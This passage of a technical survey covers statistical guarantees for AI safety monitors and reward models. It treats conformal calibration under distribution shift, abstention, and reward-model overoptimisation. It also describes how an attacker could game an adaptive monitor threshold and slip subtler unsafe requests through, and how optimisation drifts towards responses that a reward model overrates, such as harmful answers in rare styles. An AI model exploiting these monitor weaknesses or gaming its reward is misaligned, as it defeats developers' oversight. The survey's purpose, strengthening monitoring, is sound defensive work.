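Then a new unsafe conversation arrives. If it is exchangeable with the other 199, its score is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the combined ranking. The monitor misses it only if its score is below the 10th smallest of the 199, which puts it in one of the 10 lowest places. The probability of a miss is therefore 10/200, or 5%, and ties can only lower it. In general, with n examples and a threshold at the k-th smallest score, the probability of a miss is at most k/(n + 1). Limiting the probability to 1% requires at least 99 examples. With fewer, even the lowest score is too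 high a threshold, and the monitor would have to flag everything.

The same argument applies to sets of answers. For a multiple-choice question, developers can score how badly each option fits as one minus the probability the model gives it. They score the correct option for each of 199 calibration questions and use the 180th smallest score as the threshold. On a new question, the evaluator outputs every option that scores at or below the threshold, and this set contains the correct option with probability at least 180/200, or 90%.

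The 5% limit in the monitor example applies only to unsafe conversations, so it does not restrict false alarms. A monitor that assigned scores at random would satisfy it by flagging about 95% of all traffic.

The 5% is also an average over all the calibration sets the developers might have drawn. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Long, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with a guarantee for the set the developers actually drew. If the 199 examples are independent draws, about one calibration set in ten gives a true miss rate above 7%. Developers who want to be 95% sure that their own threshold misses at most 5% have to use the 5th smallest score instead of the 10th.

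### Average and per-group coverage

The monitor that was wrong on all Swahili traffic could still satisfy a 90% guarantee, because the guarantee is only an average. The most direct remedy is to calibrate each group separately. The ranking argument then applies within each group, but each group needs enough examples of its own. At 199 unsafe conversations per language, twenty languages require 3,980, and a language with only 10 examples can't have a guaranteed miss rate below 1/11, or about 9%. Developers also have to define the groups in advance. They can't treat every input as its own group, because a guarantee for each input generally requires strong assumptions or answer sets too large to be useful.

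In *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026) group inputs by how reliable the evaluator is likely to be on them. They split a small labelled sample from the new population in half. They train an audit model on one half to predict whether the old evaluator will be right about a given input, then use the other half to calibrate separate thresholds for inputs with high and low predicted reliability. The guarantee holds for the groups that the audit model defines, but for groups defined by true reliability, it weakens in proportion to how often the audit model puts an input in the wrong group.

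This method makes no assumption about how the new population differs from the old one, because all the calibration labels come from the new one. If developers can get such labels, recalibrating is the most dependable fix for natural shift, though they have to repeat it whenever the population changes again. The other methods mostly rely on old labels.

### How much coverage a shift can cost

Total variation distance limits the loss of coverage just as it limits the rise in error. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (Correia and Louizos, 2025) shows that coverage falls by at most the distance between the distribution of the calibration data and that of the data in use. If developers calibrate for 90% and the distance is 0.05, coverage is still at least 85%. To guarantee 90% at that distance, they would have to calibrate for 95%.

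The density ratio multiplies a miss rate as it does any other error rate. With 199 unsafe examples and a threshold at the 2nd smallest score, the miss rate is 1%, and a density ratio of up to 10 can raise it to 10%.

The first bound depends only on the distance between the two distributions of scores for correct answers, which is never larger than the distance between the distributions of inputs and labels. A change from chemistry questions to equally difficult history questions may therefore not reduce the guaranteed coverage. But developers need labels from deployment to know the scores of correct answers there, and Correia and Louizos consider total variation impractical to estimate from samples alone.

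They instead bound the coverage loss averaged over all targets from 0% to 100%, which is easier to estimate. For classifiers, they can do this without labels by using the scores of all the possible answers. However, the average loss can be small even when the loss is large at the target a developer cares about. Because coverage can only rise as the threshold loosens, a loss of d at one target means the average loss is at least d²/2. With an average loss of 1 percentage point, the loss at a target of 95% could therefore still be 14 points.

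Fayyazi, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *C-GRPO*, compared the total variation bound with measured coverage. Their training method uses conformal thresholds to decide how many answers a language model should generate for each problem. They calibrated it on 200 grade-school maths problems from the GSM8K dataset, with a target of 88%, and tested the thresholds on other material:

| Test problems | Estimated distance | Lower bound | Measured coverage |
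|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.00 | 87.5% | 87.9% |
| Algebra (MATH-Algebra) | 0.06 | 81.5% | 83.6% |
| Mixed competition maths (MATH-500) | 0.15 | 72.5% | 76.8% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 0.29 | 58.5% | 70.4% |

Coverage stayed above the bound in every row but fell by more than 17 points on the science questions. The agreement is also weaker evidence than it seems, because Fayyazi and colleagues estimated the distances from a few features, such as how often the model solves the problems and how much vocabulary they share with the calibration set. The distance between distributions of these features is never larger than the distance between the full distributions, so the true bounds could be lower. The paper also gives inconsistent targets for GSM8K, 88% in this comparison and 84% in another.

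### Weighting the calibration examples

Developers who know how the mix of inputs has changed can correct for it. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani et al., 2019) weights each calibration example by its density ratio. This restores the full guarantee, provided the ratios are correct and the relation between inputs and labels has not changed.

Suppose 180 of the 199 unsafe conversations are chat and 19 are code, drawn from a source that is 90% chat and 10% code, while unsafe traffic in deployment is half chat and half code. The density ratio is 0.56 for chat and 5 for code, so one code example counts as much as nine chat examples. The total weight is 195, and a new code conversation adds 5, making 200. A 5% miss rate allows a weight of 10 below the threshold. The new conversation takes up 5 of this because the method treats it as having the lowest score. The remaining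 5 allows one code example or nine chat examples below the threshold. Without weights, any nine examples could fall below it.

Weighting reduces the information in the calibration set. A common measure of what remains is the effective sample size, the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here it is about 72, so the 199 weighted examples carry about as much information as 72 equally weighted ones. A single unusual input can also use up the whole allowance. With 199 examples whose weights average 1, this happens when the input's density ratio reaches about 10.5, and the monitor then has to flag the input whatever its score.

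In practice, developers have to estimate the density ratio, usually by training a classifier to distinguish calibration inputs from current ones. If the training data has equal numbers of both and the classifier gives an input a probability p of being current, the estimated ratio is p/(1 − p).

Estimating these weights is difficult for text because long prompts almost never recur, so the classifier has to extrapolate from other prompts. It may also rely on a difference that has nothing to do with the correct label, such as the name of a newly released product. If that difference separates the two samples perfectly, every calibration example gets a weight of zero and every current input gets an infinite weight. The evaluator then has to flag everything or list every possible answer. Small errors in p also matter when p is close to 1, because the ratio p/(1 − p) is 99 at p = 0.99 and 999 at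 p = 0.999.

In *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) call the estimation infeasible on raw text and use embeddings instead. Embeddings still have hundreds of dimensions, so an input from a new subject can get an enormous weight. They therefore replace that weight with the largest weight of any calibration example, which keeps the answer sets informative but loses the full guarantee.

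The remaining guarantee is a bound like the one Barber and colleagues (2023) proved in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*. Developers can weight the calibration examples in any way they fix in advance, such as giving recent examples more weight. If the examples are independent, coverage falls below the target level by at most twice the weighted average of the total variation distances between each example's distribution and that of the new input.

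Suppose traffic drifts steadily, so the distance between today's inputs and those from j days ago is 0.001 × j. With equal weights on the last 100 days, the bound allows coverage to fall by about 10 points. Using only the last 20 days reduces this to about 2 points but discards four fifths of the examples. Lin and colleagues extend the bound to weights that developers compute from the prompts. In both versions, the distances depend on unknown labels, so developers can't calculate how much coverage they might lose.

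Lin and colleagues tested their method on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, with 16 older open models such as Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. Questions had six options, and the target coverage was 90%. They calibrated on one of 17 subjects and tested on another, which gave 272 ordered pairs. With ordinary calibration, every model's coverage was well below 90% on some pairs, and several models had this problem on more than half. Weighting raised the median coverage of every model and helped most where the shortfall was largest, but it made the answer sets somewhat larger, and coverage on some pairs was still below the target. The method needs a batch of prompts from the new subject, so it can't help with the first few.

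Weighting by input does not help when the inputs stay the same but the evaluator's scores change. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (Hu and Su, 2026) found that coverage fell from 90% to 74% when models read other agents' unanimous wrong answers to the same questions.

It is also generally not enough when the relation between inputs and labels changes. In *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026) studied this using image classifiers with a coverage target of 80%. After they altered the appearance of handwritten digits and added noise, coverage fell to 72% at a moderate noise level and 24% at the highest.

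They then recalibrated on the altered images, using the classifier's own predictions as labels. At the highest noise level, this raised coverage only from 24% to 33%. With such labels, the answer sets contain at most the classifier's first choice, so coverage can't exceed its accuracy. Replacing the least certain labels with random ones raised coverage to 53% by loosening the threshold. Developers who let a monitor label its own new traffic would have a similar problem, since the labels would include its mistakes.

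### Widening the threshold for every shift of a given size

Developers who can't estimate a shift may still assume a limit on its size. They can then choose a threshold that works for every shift within that limit. If the density ratio is at most 10, they need a miss rate of at most 0.5% on the calibration distribution to guarantee at most 5% in use. With 199 examples, this means using the lowest score as the threshold. The monitor will raise more false alarms, and the threshold will depend on a single example, which may be mislabelled.

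Other methods rely on a bound on how much scores can change. Suppose that every unsafe conversation in use is a slightly altered version of one from the calibration distribution, and that the alteration lowers its score by at most 0.05. If the ordinary threshold is 0.62, lowering it to 0.57 restores the 5% guarantee. Siahkali and colleagues derive such a bound from the size of the alteration and the classifier's sensitivity to it.

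The usual Wasserstein distance is less strict, because it limits only the average movement. An average of 0.01 still allows 20% of the scores to fall by 0.05 each. Long and colleagues also consider the Lévy–Prokhorov distance, which allows a small share of scores to change arbitrarily and the rest to move a little. For example, 2% of unsafe conversations might be entirely new, while the scores of the others fall by at most 0.03. The 6th smallest of the 199 scores gives a miss rate of 3%, and developers can subtract 0.03 from that score to allow for the small changes. The new conversations add at most 2%, so the total miss rate is at most 5%. Cauchois and colleagues developed a similar method for f-divergences, a family of measures that compare two distributions through their density ratio.

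All these guarantees depend on a limit on the size of the shift, which the calibration data can't supply. Developers could estimate it from how much scores shifted between past months, but a new product or a new group of users might cause a larger shift. Handling attackers who alter each input requires separate methods, because attackers can choose the alteration after seeing the evaluator's response.

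### Unknown mixtures of known groups

The problem is easier when developers know which groups exist and only their proportions change. For each group, they can find a threshold that misses at most 5% of unsafe cases, then apply the lowest one to all traffic. If the thresholds are 0.70 for chat, 0.55 for code and 0.40 for medical questions, a threshold of 0.40 misses at most 5% of unsafe cases in each group, and therefore in any mixture of them. It also flags more harmless chat than a threshold of 0.70 would.

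Wang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts*, tested this worst-case rule on 100 mixtures of 26 groups of images, with a coverage target of 95%. The rule met the target on every mixture, but its coverage was far higher than necessary. Ordinary calibration fell below the target on some mixtures.

Wang and colleagues propose a less cautious method. They train a classifier to predict which group an input comes from and weight each group's calibration scores by the predicted probability. They prove that this gives the desired coverage if the classifier's probabilities are exactly right. It is also enough for the probabilities to be calibrated within every possible mixture of groups, so that, for example, 30% of the inputs given a 30% chance of being code are code. A version that uses the average prediction over a batch of inputs only requires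 that average to match each group's true share in every possible mixture.

Wang and colleagues consider this last condition easy to satisfy, but it is demanding if the traffic could consist entirely of chat. The average prediction would then have to be 100% chat, which requires the classifier to assign every chat conversation a 100% probability of being chat. Developers who know the classifier's error rates can estimate the shares another way. Suppose it labels 90% of chat and 20% of code as chat. If it labels 55% of current traffic as chat, the true share of chat is 50%, because 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.55.

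Wang and colleagues also tested a detector of false answers that the language model Llama-3-8B gave to trivia and maths questions. As in the monitor example, they calibrated it only on the cases it was supposed to catch. They varied the proportions of trivia and maths over 100 mixtures. With ordinary calibration, recall averaged close to the target but varied widely between mixtures. It varied less when they gave more weight to calibration questions that resembled the new question. This weighted version can be used without knowing the groups, but it has no proof of coverage.

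### Adjusting the threshold during use

If developers learn the correct labels soon after each decision, they can keep correcting the threshold. Gibbs and Candès (2021) introduced this approach in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*. Let a_t be the miss rate that the monitor aims for on the t-th unsafe conversation, and let m_t be 1 if it misses that conversation and 0 if it catches it. For a 5% target, the update is

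a_(t+1) = a_t + γ(0.05 − m_t),

where γ is a small step size. Each miss makes the monitor stricter, and each catch makes it slightly more lenient. If a_t falls to zero or below, the monitor flags everything until it recovers.

Adding up the updates over T unsafe conversations gives an average miss rate of exactly

0.05 + (a_1 − a_(T+1)) / (γT).

Since the monitor can't miss anything once a_t reaches zero, a_t never falls below −γ. With γ = 0.01, a_1 = 0.05 and T = 10,000, the average miss rate is therefore at most 5.06%. This bound holds for any sequence of conversations, wherever they come from.

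But the guarantee covers only the long-run average. All 500 or so permitted misses could fall in the same week or concern the same kind of harm. An attacker could also exploit the update. If the monitor catches 900 blatant requests in a row, a_t rises from 5% to 50%, and the threshold moves up to the median calibration score. About 50 subtler requests could then get through before the monitor becomes strict again.

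The method also requires developers to find out which unsafe conversations the monitor missed. This is harder than finding out whether a weather forecast was wrong, because nobody normally reviews the conversations that a monitor has passed. Developers would have to label a random sample of them, and if unsafe conversations are rare, even a large sample will contain few misses.

### Refusing to answer

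An evaluator can pass uncertain cases to a person or a more expensive model. For this to be safe, developers need a limit on the error rate among the cases the evaluator decides itself. Ordinary conformal coverage does not provide one. Suppose an evaluator produces answer sets for 1,000 questions. For 600 questions, the set has several options, including the correct one. For the other 400, the set has only one option, and in 100 of these sets that option is wrong. Coverage is 90%, but if the evaluator answers only when the set has one option, 25% of its answers are wrong.

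Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT-JEV*, directly limit the error rate among answered cases. Their language models choose from a list of options and answer only if the estimated risk is below a threshold. To set the threshold, the researchers try candidates from strict to lenient on held-out, labelled calibration data. For each candidate, they compute an upper confidence limit on the error rate among answered cases, and they stop when this limit exceeds the target. If the data in use resemble the calibration data, the error rate is below the target with 90% confidence. The researchers give no guarantee for unseen shifts, so they measure how often the method fails on them.

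They used two Qwen3 models, with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, on nine shifted datasets. The shifts included new subjects, different proportions of each label and reworded options. With three training runs per model, this gave 27 tests for each, although the runs shared test questions. The target was an error rate of 10% among answers:

| Rule for answering | Answer rate (0.6B / 4B) | Error among answers (0.6B / 4B) | Tests over target (0.6B / 4B) |
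|---|---|---|---|
| Learned risk estimate, certified threshold | 38% / 56% | 6% / 5% | 5 / 3 |
| Model's highest probability, certified threshold | 43% / 56% | 16% / 8% | 15 / 5 |
| Conformal set with a single option | 54% / 74% | 25% / 12% | 14 / 9 |

The learned estimate combined several signals, including the number of options and the gap between the two most likely ones. It made the small model's answers much safer, but the model then left 62% of cases undecided.

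When Saeed and colleagues used only familiar data to certify thresholds at a 5% target error rate, the small model answered none of the shifted questions and the larger one answered 1.4%. They had too few labelled cases to certify such a low error rate. There were almost no failures, but this meant little because the models hardly ever answered.

Refusal also depends on how well the evaluator can detect its own mistakes. On two datasets with many options, 30–60% of the small model's most confident decisions were wrong, so no threshold could have let it answer many questions safely. When the researchers removed the correct option, their full system still answered about 60% of the time.

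*Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) requires a minimum answer rate as well as a limit on the error rate, because an evaluator that refuses nearly everything is safe but useless. The procedure either certifies that a threshold meets both limits or reports that it can't certify one. It uses old labelled examples to check the error rate and current unlabelled inputs to check the answer rate. It assumes that the correct labels have not changed and that the density ratio has a known upper limit. The data needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the margin between the required answer rate and the highest one achievable, so halving the margin takes about four times as much data.

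In 1,024 synthetic settings, the procedure issued 583 certificates when it had the true density ratios and only 8 when it had to estimate them. None of them was wrong. In 662 settings, a simpler method that treated estimated ratios as exact broke the limits significantly more often than allowed. Liu and colleagues also prove that if developers know only an upper limit on the density ratio, no amount of data can always make up for not knowing the ratios themselves.

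They then applied the procedure to a question-answering system that they had calibrated on Wikipedia passages (SQuAD) and wanted to use on news articles (NewsQA). The procedure issued no certificate. Their later analysis suggested that no threshold could have met the required answer rate at the permitted error rate, so calibration could not have helped until the system became more accurate on news.

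## Theorems about evaluators that a policy is optimised against

A policy trained on a reward model's scores drifts towards responses that the reward model overrates. The reward model's score r̂(y) for a response y is the true reward r*(y) plus an error. The policy can raise its score by increasing either term, so optimisation favours larger errors as well as better responses.

The harm from optimising against a learned evaluator depends on how common its large errors are. If true rewards and errors are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.5, error accounts on average for a fifth of any score's distance above the mean, so true reward still rises with the score. But if true reward has a ceiling and the evaluator scores a few bad responses above it, strong enough optimisation will produce almost only those responses.

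### Low average error with a bad policy

In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2025), Lukas Fluri, Leon Lang and colleagues ask when a low error on the training distribution guarantees a good policy. They define a reward model's error as the average of |r̂ − r*| over the training data, divided by the range of true rewards. A policy's regret is the true reward it loses compared with the best policy, scaled so that the worst possible policy has a regret of 1. A training distribution is "safe" for the limits ε and L if every policy that is optimal according to a reward model with an error of at most ε has a regret below L.

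The main negative result is that a training distribution is unsafe if some policy has a regret of at least L and everything that policy does makes up less than a share ε of the training data. The proof uses a reward model that is correct everywhere except on the bad policy's responses, all of which it gives the top score. The errors affect less than ε of the data and none is larger than the full range, so the average error is below ε, but no policy can score higher than the bad one.

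Fluri and colleagues describe a chatbot that answers harmful requests but writes a cat emoji in place of every space. Almost no training data looks like this, so a reward model could give every such answer the top score while barely raising its average error.

If there are enough unusual styles, every training distribution is unsafe. Suppose ε is 1% and a chatbot could give harmful answers in 200 styles that don't overlap. Their shares of the training data add up to at most 100%, so at least one style makes up 0.5% or less, and the theorem applies to it. Collecting more varied data can change which style is rarest, but that style's share will still be at most 0.5%.

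A small enough average error does guarantee low regret if the training distribution gives every response some probability. For a single prompt, a reward model can score a response above another that is better by L only if its errors on the two add up to at least L. Its average error is then at least L times the probability of the rarest response. If L is 0.1 and the rarest response has a probability of one in a million, developers need an average error below one in ten million to rule out such a mistake. Fluri and colleagues prove a similar condition for tasks with many steps and show that it is tight to within a factor of √2. Language models have far more than a million possible responses, so developers can't meet the condition in practice.

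These worst-case results establish that a harmful reward model with low average error exists, but not that ordinary training is likely to find it. Fluri and colleagues describe them as weak evidence that current methods are not ready for high-stakes use. Transformation coverage would exclude some of the bad cases, because a reward model that scores an answer the same in all 200 styles can't overrate it in only one. Training on transformed copies may therefore help, but the guarantee has to come from how the reward model generalises, because low average error is not enough.

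### What regularisation changes

Fluri and colleagues also prove a guarantee for training with the usual penalty for moving away from the starting point, or reference policy. If the average error is small enough, the resulting policy has less regret than the reference policy. The training data must give every response some probability, and the reference policy must not already maximise the penalised true reward. The guarantee is weak if the reference policy is poor, and the required error may again be tiny.

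The negative result also holds with the penalty, under a stricter condition. The reward model must overrate the worst policy's responses by enough to outweigh the penalty, and these larger errors raise its average error more. Those responses must therefore make up at most ε/(1 + C) of the training data, where C depends on the penalty and its weight. For example, if ε is 1% and C is 9, the limit is 0.1%.

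The most common penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of the density ratio between the new policy and the reference. With a penalty weight of λ, the optimal policy gives each response a probability proportional to

π_ref(y) · exp(r̂(y)/λ),

where π_ref(y) is its probability under the reference policy. Suppose λ = 0.05 and the reference policy gives a certain harmful response once in a million attempts. If the reward model scores that response 0.69 above all others, its probability rises to about 50%. The mistake adds less than one millionth to the average error on a 0–1 scale.

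Fluri and colleagues prove a general version for reward models trained on preferences between responses from the reference policy. The training distribution is unsafe if, for every prompt, there is a bad response that the reference policy is sufficiently unlikely to give. They expect language models to meet this condition, because these models put most of their probability on a tiny fraction of the possible responses.

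### How much selection can magnify errors

Best-of-N selection is the simplest way to optimise against a reward model. The reference policy writes N responses, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Its effect on the reward model's error has a simple bound. Let w(y) be the density ratio between the selected response and a single draw from the reference policy. Averages over selected responses are the same as averages over reference responses weighted by w, so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

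E_selected |r̂ − r*| = E_ref [ w · |r̂ − r*| ] ≤ √( E_ref[w²] ) · √( E_ref[(r̂ − r*)²] ).

The last factor is the root-mean-square error on ordinary responses, and the factor before it is the root of the mean squared density ratio.

To find that ratio, let u be the share of reference responses that score below a given one, so u is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 if there are no ties. The best of N responses has a rank below u only if all N do, which has probability u^N. Its density is the derivative, N·u^(N−1), and therefore

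E_ref[w²] = ∫₀¹ N²·u^(2N−2) du = N² / (2N − 1).

This is about N/2 for large N, while the largest single ratio is N. Ties broken at random can only lower the mean square, because they average the ratio over the tied responses.

The table applies the bound to a reward model with a root-mean-square error of 0.05 on a 0–1 scale. The last column shows the actual expected error for one such model. It gives the top score only to 0.25% of responses, all of which deserve 0, and scores the rest correctly.

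| N | Mean squared ratio | Bound on expected error | Actual error in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| 16 | 8.3 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| 128 | 64 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| 512 | 256 | 0.80 | 0.72 |

At N = 512 the bound is almost uninformative, since an error can't exceed 1. The example still comes close to the bound, because a sample of 512 contains at least one of the overrated responses 72% of the time. At N = 16 the bound is loose for this model, but a model whose errors grow with rank in proportion to w would reach it exactly.

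Developers can't detect the problem from the reward model's scores. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) points out that the highest-scoring of N responses outscores a fresh one with probability N/(N + 1) under the same reward model. At N = 512 that probability is 99.8%, regardless of what happens to the true reward.

KL divergence is also a poor warning sign, because a policy can stay within a modest KL limit and still greatly magnify the reward model's errors. For best-of-N, the KL divergence is often said to equal ln N − (N − 1)/N, but *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) shows that this formula is only an upper bound. Between N = 16 and N = 512, the formula rises from 1.8 to 5.2, less than threefold, while the mean squared ratio rises 31-fold.

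### Covering one good policy

The same question arises in offline reinforcement learning, which trains a policy on a fixed dataset without collecting more. Theorists there use "concentrability" for the limit on the density ratio that defines distributional coverage. All-policy concentrability requires one constant to limit the ratio for every possible policy. Che (2025), in *A Tutorial*, explains why this is usually unrealistic. In the game of Go, for almost any position, some policy can reach it, so even data spread evenly over all positions gives a constant that grows with the number of positions. For a language model, one possible policy always gives the response that is rarest in the data, so the constant is at least one divided by that response's probability in the data.

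Single-policy concentrability requires the limit to hold for only one policy, called the comparator. This is normally a good policy that developers would like to match.

Offline guarantees need some assumption of this kind because the data can't determine the value of a response it doesn't contain. The true reward function could be either of two that agree on the whole dataset but differ on an absent response, which is excellent under one and terrible under the other. No algorithm can tell the two apart from the data, so any rule for using that response is wrong in one of the two cases. Steier (2025) says in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* that if the constant is infinite, nobody can guarantee an improved policy without further assumptions.

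*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) quantifies this for methods that choose among a reference policy's responses. Let C be the comparator's mean squared density ratio, which is never larger than its maximum ratio, and let ε now be the reward model's root-mean-square error. For every such method, however many responses it samples, and every achievable C of at least 16, there is a case in which the method's average true reward falls short of the comparator's by at least ¼·ε√C. With ε = 0.05, the shortfall is at least 0.05 at C = 16 and at least 0.25 at C = 400.

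Developers therefore have to improve the reward model or the reference policy's coverage of good responses. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) describes a line of work that takes the second approach by fine-tuning the reference policy so that it samples good responses more often.

Covering one good policy is not always enough in tasks with many steps. In Che's list of known results, it is enough when rewards and transitions are linear in known features and the data comes from running a policy, but not when developers assume only that their function class can represent the value of a single policy.

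### Pessimism

Even if the data covers a good policy, optimisation can still favour a different policy that the data doesn't cover. Pessimism prevents this by lowering each score according to how uncertain it is. Suppose developers know a margin m(y) such that |r̂(y) − r*(y)| ≤ m(y) for every response, and they choose the policy with the highest average of r̂ − m. Since r̂ − m never exceeds r*,

true reward of the chosen policy
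≥ its average of r̂ − m
≥ the comparator's average of r̂ − m
≥ the comparator's true reward − 2 × its average margin.

The last line includes only the margin on the comparator's responses, so the reward model can be badly wrong elsewhere as long as the margins there are wide enough. For example, a response with a score of 0.95 and a margin of 0.60 ranks below one with a score of 0.80 and a margin of 0.05, because subtracting the margins leaves 0.35 and 0.75.

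But developers don't know the margins, and best-of-N offers only a crude substitute, which is to keep N small. Huang and colleagues prove that, apart from constants and logarithms, best-of-N's shortfall against the comparator is at most C/N + √(N·ε²) for rewards between 0 and 1. A larger sample is more likely to contain a response as good as the comparator's, which reduces the first term, but it is also more likely to contain an overrated response, which increases the second. At the best N, the total is proportional to ε^(2/3), and a matching lower bound shows that best-of-N can't do better in general. If the reward model's error falls by a factor of 1,000, this guarantee improves only by a factor of 100, whereas the limit of √(C·ε²) improves by a factor of 1,000. Best-of-N does much better if the comparator's largest density ratio is small and developers tune N to it.

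Huang and colleagues' alternative reaches the √(C·ε²) limit up to a constant factor. It gives each response with score r̂ a weight of (r̂ − c)/β, or zero if the score is below the cut-off c. Developers choose β, and the method finds the c that makes the average weight 1. Suppose 50% of reference responses score 0.2, 40% score 0.6 and 10% score 1.0. With β = 0.1, the cut-off is 0.48 and the weights are 0, 1.2 and 5.2. The method then returns a middle-scoring response 48% of the time and a top-scoring one 52% of the time, while best-of-N with a large N would nearly always return a top-scoring one. The method samples from this distribution by estimating c from one batch of responses, then accepting each response in a second batch with a probability proportional to its weight. It returns the first one accepted.

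These weights are optimal under a penalty on the mean squared density ratio, the quantity in the Cauchy–Schwarz bound. With rewards between 0 and 1, no response can become more than 1/β + 1 times as likely as before, which is 21 times at β = 0.05. A KL penalty with the same coefficient allows a factor of up to e^20, or about 485 million.

The guarantee does not weaken as N grows, but the method needs a number of samples proportional to 1/ε, compared with ε^(−2/3) for best-of-N with the best choice of N. At ε = 0.001, that is 1,000 samples versus 100, ignoring constants. Huang and colleagues prove that any method that reaches the limit needs at least about 1/ε samples. Developers also have to set β using C and ε, which they may not know. The guarantee is only a lower bound on performance, so actual performance can still decline with N while staying above it.

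Sriraman and Block (2026) report in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* that, in practice, well-tuned best-of-N mostly either outperformed this method or matched it with fewer samples. They think this is partly because the theory uses the wrong measures. Developers train reward models on comparisons and often evaluate policies by win rate, the share of comparisons in which people prefer the policy's response. Sriraman and Block therefore measure the reward model's error as the share of pairs of reference responses that it ranks wrongly. They prove that best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal for win rate up to a logarithmic factor.

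Large values of N remain risky on this measure too. Since the density ratio is at most N, the win rate according to the reward model can exceed the true win rate by up to N times the ranking error. With a 1% error, this bound is 16 percentage points at N = 16 and vacuous by N = 100. Real reward models are often much less accurate. LeVine and colleagues found an error of about 28% on English pairs, which makes the bound vacuous at N = 4.

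As a simple fix, Sriraman and Block propose choosing at random from the top-scoring 1/M of the samples. With M = 16 and N = 512, developers would pick one of the 32 top-scoring responses. The density ratio never exceeds about 16, however large N becomes. Its mean square is also about 16, so the Cauchy–Schwarz bound in the earlier example falls from 0.80 to about 0.20. Developers still have to choose M. Win rate is also a doubtful objective where a rare response could do serious harm, because a disastrous answer counts as one loss, the same as an answer only slightly worse than its competitor.

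### Penalising unfamiliar responses

These methods all control how strongly developers select for high scores, but none checks whether a particular response is unusual. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, estimate a separate penalty for each response. They train a smaller network to predict the activations in the tenth layer of a frozen reward model, using ordinary responses from the policy and no labels. The predictor should therefore be accurate only on familiar responses. When choosing among N responses, they subtract a multiple of the squared prediction error from each score. Reinforcement learning researchers have long used a similar error as a reward for exploring unfamiliar situations, whereas "caution" uses it as a penalty.

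In the main experiment, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote up to 512 responses to each problem, and a small reward model from the OpenAssistant project scored them. Yu and colleagues trained the predictor only on answers to GSM8K, the grade-school maths problems. They then tested it on new GSM8K problems, on the harder maths of MATH-500 and on BIG-Bench Hard, a varied set of difficult reasoning tasks. The table gives the best accuracy at any N, followed by the accuracy at N = 512:

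| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 79.3% / 71.5% | 11.5% / 8.5% | 17.3% / 1.7% |
| Reward model and penalty | 82.6% / 81.1% | 12.3% / 10.1% | 18.5% / 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% / 80.3% | 13.6% / 11.9% | 22.9% / 22.1% |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K. According to the paper's text, accuracy rose steadily with N, but the table shows a fall of 1.5 points from the peak. On the two unfamiliar datasets, selecting the most familiar response and ignoring the reward model worked best. The reward model's scores were evidently harmful on BIG-Bench Hard, and adding the penalty only partly offset the harm.

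The predictor's design affected the results. When Yu and colleagues replaced the reward model's activations with those of a random network, accuracy on GSM8K at N = 512 was at most 74.9%, compared with 81.0% for the best setting of their own method in the same test. Larger predictors matched the activations more closely but gave slightly worse selections, probably because they also predicted the activations of unusual responses well. The paper gives the penalty's weight as 0.2 in one place and 0.8 in another. The main results probably used 0.8, since a weight of 0.2 gave only 72.5% in the separate test.

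Part of the improvement may come from formatting. The prompt required the final answer in a particular form, and Yu and colleagues note that many responses gave the right answer in a different form. The penalty removed these responses because they looked unusual. Removing them helps on a benchmark, but it is weaker evidence that the penalty detects bad reasoning.

The paper also proves a theorem in a simplified setting where responses are normally distributed vectors and both the true reward and the reward model are linear. The true reward depends only on a small set of directions, and the reward model agrees with it on those. In the simplest case, the true reward is a and the reward model's score is a + b, where a and b are independent standard normal variables. Best-of-N then achieves 1/√2, or 71%, of the best available true reward at every N. If the penalty is |b|, the penalised score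 a + b − |b| never exceeds a, and the argument for pessimism limits the average shortfall from the best available reward to 0.80 at every N. At N = 512, the best available reward averages 3.04, of which best-of-N gets 2.15 and the penalised version gets at least 2.24. As N grows, the penalised version's share approaches 100%. The general theorem establishes the same pattern when the predictor is wide enough.

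The theorem supports the general idea better than it supports the method in the experiments. In the linear setting, the true reward of ordinary best-of-N keeps rising with N, so this setting doesn't reproduce the decline that the penalty is meant to prevent. The proof also assumes that the predictor's training data lies entirely within the directions on which the reward model is correct, whereas the training data in the experiments came from the policy itself. A linear predictor trained on the policy's full range of responses would match its target everywhere, so the penalty would be zero.

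The experiments kept the policy fixed and only chose among its responses. A policy trained on the penalised score could learn to produce bad responses that the predictor rates as familiar, so the penalty would be subject to the same kind of shift as the reward model. Researchers use related detectors of unfamiliar inputs in monitors, and an attacker could evade those in the same way.

### Collecting fresh labels

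Developers can label the policy's new responses and retrain the reward model during optimisation, instead of limiting how far the policy moves. In the Cauchy–Schwarz bound, each round of retraining resets the density ratio to 1.

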